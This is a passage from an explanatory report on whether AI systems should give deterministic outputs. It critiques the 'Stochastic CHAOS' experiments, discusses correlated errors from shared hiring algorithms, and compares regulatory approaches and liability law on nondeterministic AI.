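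Testing with sampling off can also miss failures that customers will encounter with sampling on, as Angell and colleagues' tests of a small Llama model showed. If customers will also use the model with sampling off, the test correctly measures failures on the exact requests it contains. Sampling may still help testers find other failures, because a harmful reply that the model nearly gave to one wording of a request may be the reply it gives to another.

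### Do the *Stochastic CHAOS* experiments show that determinism does harm?

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest attack on determinism. It argues that deterministic inference "kills" a language model's ability to express uncertainty, hides its abilities and makes it look safer than it is. On this view, a model is a probability distribution over possible replies, and forcing it to give one fixed reply discards most of the information in that distribution.

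Their first experiment used 17 models, none newer than the GPT-4o generation, on four standard language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. They reworded the test items in three ways and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. Taking the majority of ten sampled answers usually preserved more accuracy than taking a single answer with sampling off. GPT-4o kept 87% to 93% of its accuracy with voting and 75% to 84% without.

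In the second experiment, open models had to detect sentiment and sarcasm in online reviews and comments after seeing a few worked examples. For most models, the majority answer from 16 samples was 8 to 22 percentage points more accurate than the single answer. The strongest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, gained less, at most about 5 points for sentiment and 10 for sarcasm.

Neither experiment tests determinism, because each compares one answer with a vote among ten or sixteen. Voting alone can produce gains of this size, as it did for chatbot B, the insurance chatbot that picks its words at random. Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly on only 40% of runs, the majority of nine runs is right 27% of the time. To separate the effect of voting from that of random sampling, Joshi and colleagues would have needed to report the accuracy of a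 single sampled answer too.

A majority vote can also be deterministic. An operator who fixes 16 random seeds and uses a batch-invariant server will get the same 16 answers, and therefore the same majority, every time. At the start of their paper, Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from variation caused by the server, but in their experiments they treat "deterministic inference" as if it meant taking the single most probable token at each step. Batch-invariant servers do not require that.

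There are also reasons to doubt the numbers. The paper labels its chart of accuracy against the number of samples a "placeholder", yet describes results from it. It reports a range of 0.89 to 0.96 for one model and then lists two values below 0.89. Its models include a Llama 3 with 7 billion parameters, a size Meta did not release.

The experiments are therefore weak evidence that a single answer with sampling off can underestimate what a model could achieve with several attempts. They do not show that making a system reproducible damages it. Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and for checking that an update has not broken anything.

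They also propose a useful alternative to identical outputs, which they call distributional reproducibility. Individual replies may differ, but the mix of replies, including the error rate, must stay the same across seeds, hardware and traffic levels. A drug regulator could apply this to AI much as manufacturers already apply limits to a potency test. The manufacturer would state how much the results vary, show that the variation is acceptable for the intended use, and monitor it for changes.

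### One arbitrary rule for everybody

Making a system consistent can also concentrate its errors on the same people. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision does not usually wrong the person it affects merely because it is arbitrary. An employer who rejects a good applicant for a silly reason has made a mistake, but the applicant can try elsewhere. The moral problem arises when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, because the same silly reason may then shut the applicant out of many jobs.

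Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. The employers make 1,000 wrongful rejections in total, whichever systems they use.

| How the employers decide | Rejected by all ten | Rejected by none |
|---|---|---|
| Ten systems with independent errors | Almost certainly nobody | About 349 people |
| One shared deterministic system, given the same application | 100 people | 900 people |

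The average error rate is the same in both cases. When errors are independent, nearly everyone receives several offers, but with the shared system, 100 qualified people receive none, and applying again doesn't help them.

Creel and Hellman suggest adding randomness to such decisions, so that an arbitrary rule does not always exclude the same people. Two equally good applicants to the same employer could then get different answers by luck. But if the rule is arbitrary, their results already depend on luck, because they depend on who happens to have the feature the rule penalises. Adding randomness spreads the bad luck beyond that one group.

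The harm in their argument comes from everyone using the same rule, rather than from determinism itself. Ten employers with ten different deterministic systems would also spread the errors, provided the systems made different mistakes. A random system does little for someone it rejects 99% of the time. The argument is much stronger for jobs and loans than for manufacturing. In hiring and lending, there may be no single right answer and a rejected person needs other chances, whereas nobody would benefit from randomly choosing which cracked vials to reject.

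### What other rules ask for

Most other rules on AI and safety-critical software do not require a model to give identical outputs. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their life. A system can meet this requirement even if it words its replies differently each time, as long as its performance stays steady. Repeating answers exactly is not enough, because accuracy can still fall when the data change. The article also requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and protection against inputs designed to cause mistakes.

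These obligations do not apply yet. According to IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026), the latest starting dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, the 2020 guidelines on testing AI, accepts that some systems are nondeterministic and advises that testers may have to run a test many times and judge the results statistically. It also recommends metamorphic testing, which can detect erratic behaviour. As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no requirements. ISO/IEC has since started a separate series on testing AI, numbered 42119.

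Aviation guidance comes closest to Annex 22 but is more precise about the system boundary. DO-178B, the 1992 guidance on aircraft software, allowed developers to qualify a software tool only if it gave the same output for the same input "when operating in the same environment", a condition that addresses the question Annex 22 leaves open. Under the current edition, DO-178C, reviewers look for specific causes of varying behaviour in the aircraft's own code, such as uninitialised variables and tasks that interfere with each other, and testing includes abnormal inputs.

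For machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) pays more attention to erratic behaviour. Its 2024 concept paper asks developers to show that a trained model is stable, so that a small change in the input produces only a small change in the output. In symbols, if $x$ and $x'$ are two inputs and $f$ is the model,

$$\|x - x'\| < \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \|f(x) - f(x')\| < \varepsilon$$

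The developer has to choose $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ to suit the task. This works well for a model that estimates a runway's position from a camera image, since both the image and the position are numerical. It is harder to apply to text, because adding the word "not" is a small change to the input that should make a large difference to the output. EASA proposed formal rules and guidance on trustworthy AI in November 2025.

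The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) largely treats variation in medical devices as something to measure. In its 2022 guidance, it asks manufacturers of devices that take measurements from medical images to report the uncertainty of those measurements. For AI devices, it also accepts "predetermined change control plans", and it issued final guidance on them in December 2024. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes how it intends to change a model, how it will test each change and what the risks are. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. These plans address changes to the model after approval, which testing it with identical inputs on the day of approval cannot detect.

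The FDA's approach to drugs also differs from the European draft. According to Drapeau, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance proposes a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for one defined use. In April 2026 the agency sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The FDA relied on an existing rule about that unit's responsibilities, and the rule would apply equally if the model were deterministic.

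The table shows how each set of rules deals with the three problems.

| Rules | Different answers to the same request | Erratic answers to similar requests | Changes in the rest of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 | Not allowed in critical uses | Covered indirectly, through representative test data | Change control and monitoring |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Allowed if performance stays steady | Robustness, including to hostile inputs | Resilience to faults in the system and its surroundings |
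| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 | Repeated tests and statistics | Metamorphic testing | Attention to the starting state |
| DO-178C | Code reviews for known causes | Tests with abnormal inputs | Strict control of versions |
| EASA concept paper | Not the main concern | Explicit limits on sensitivity | Monitoring that inputs stay within the approved range |
| FDA device guidance | Reported uncertainty, for image measurements | Tests across groups of patients | Plans for changes, agreed in advance |

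### Foreseeability and proof in liability law

If an AI system causes harm, it is usually a weak defence in negligence law for its operator to argue that nobody could have predicted the particular output, because courts mainly consider whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned a boy. The House of Lords held the defendants liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

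The same reasoning should apply to an insurer that knows its chatbot gives wrong answers about 3% of the time. The insurer can foresee that some customers will be misled, even though it cannot say which ones. Its test results would make it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen this.

Nondeterminism is a bigger problem when a customer has to prove what happened. If a chatbot gives a particular wrong answer on 10% of runs, an expert who repeats the customer's question ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing it, so the customer's best evidence is a record of the original conversation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about bereavement fares. The passenger had kept a screenshot, so the tribunal did not need to know whether the chatbot would give the same answer again.

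Determinism would help a claimant only if somebody could reconstruct everything that affected the answer, including the model version and the retrieved documents. Usually only the operator has that information. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, allows courts to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult.

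The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. The insurer's customer, who lost money by relying on a wrong answer, would have to use contract or negligence law instead. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

Courts do not always need to see a failure repeated. In a 2015 case about Boston Scientific pacemakers, the EU's Court of Justice decided that if devices in a series have a potential defect, a court may treat any of them as defective without proof that that particular one would have failed. The patients' vulnerability mattered, because a failure could kill them. If courts extended this reasoning to AI, a claimant could rely on evidence that a system fails unacceptably often, even if nobody could reproduce the failure that caused the harm.
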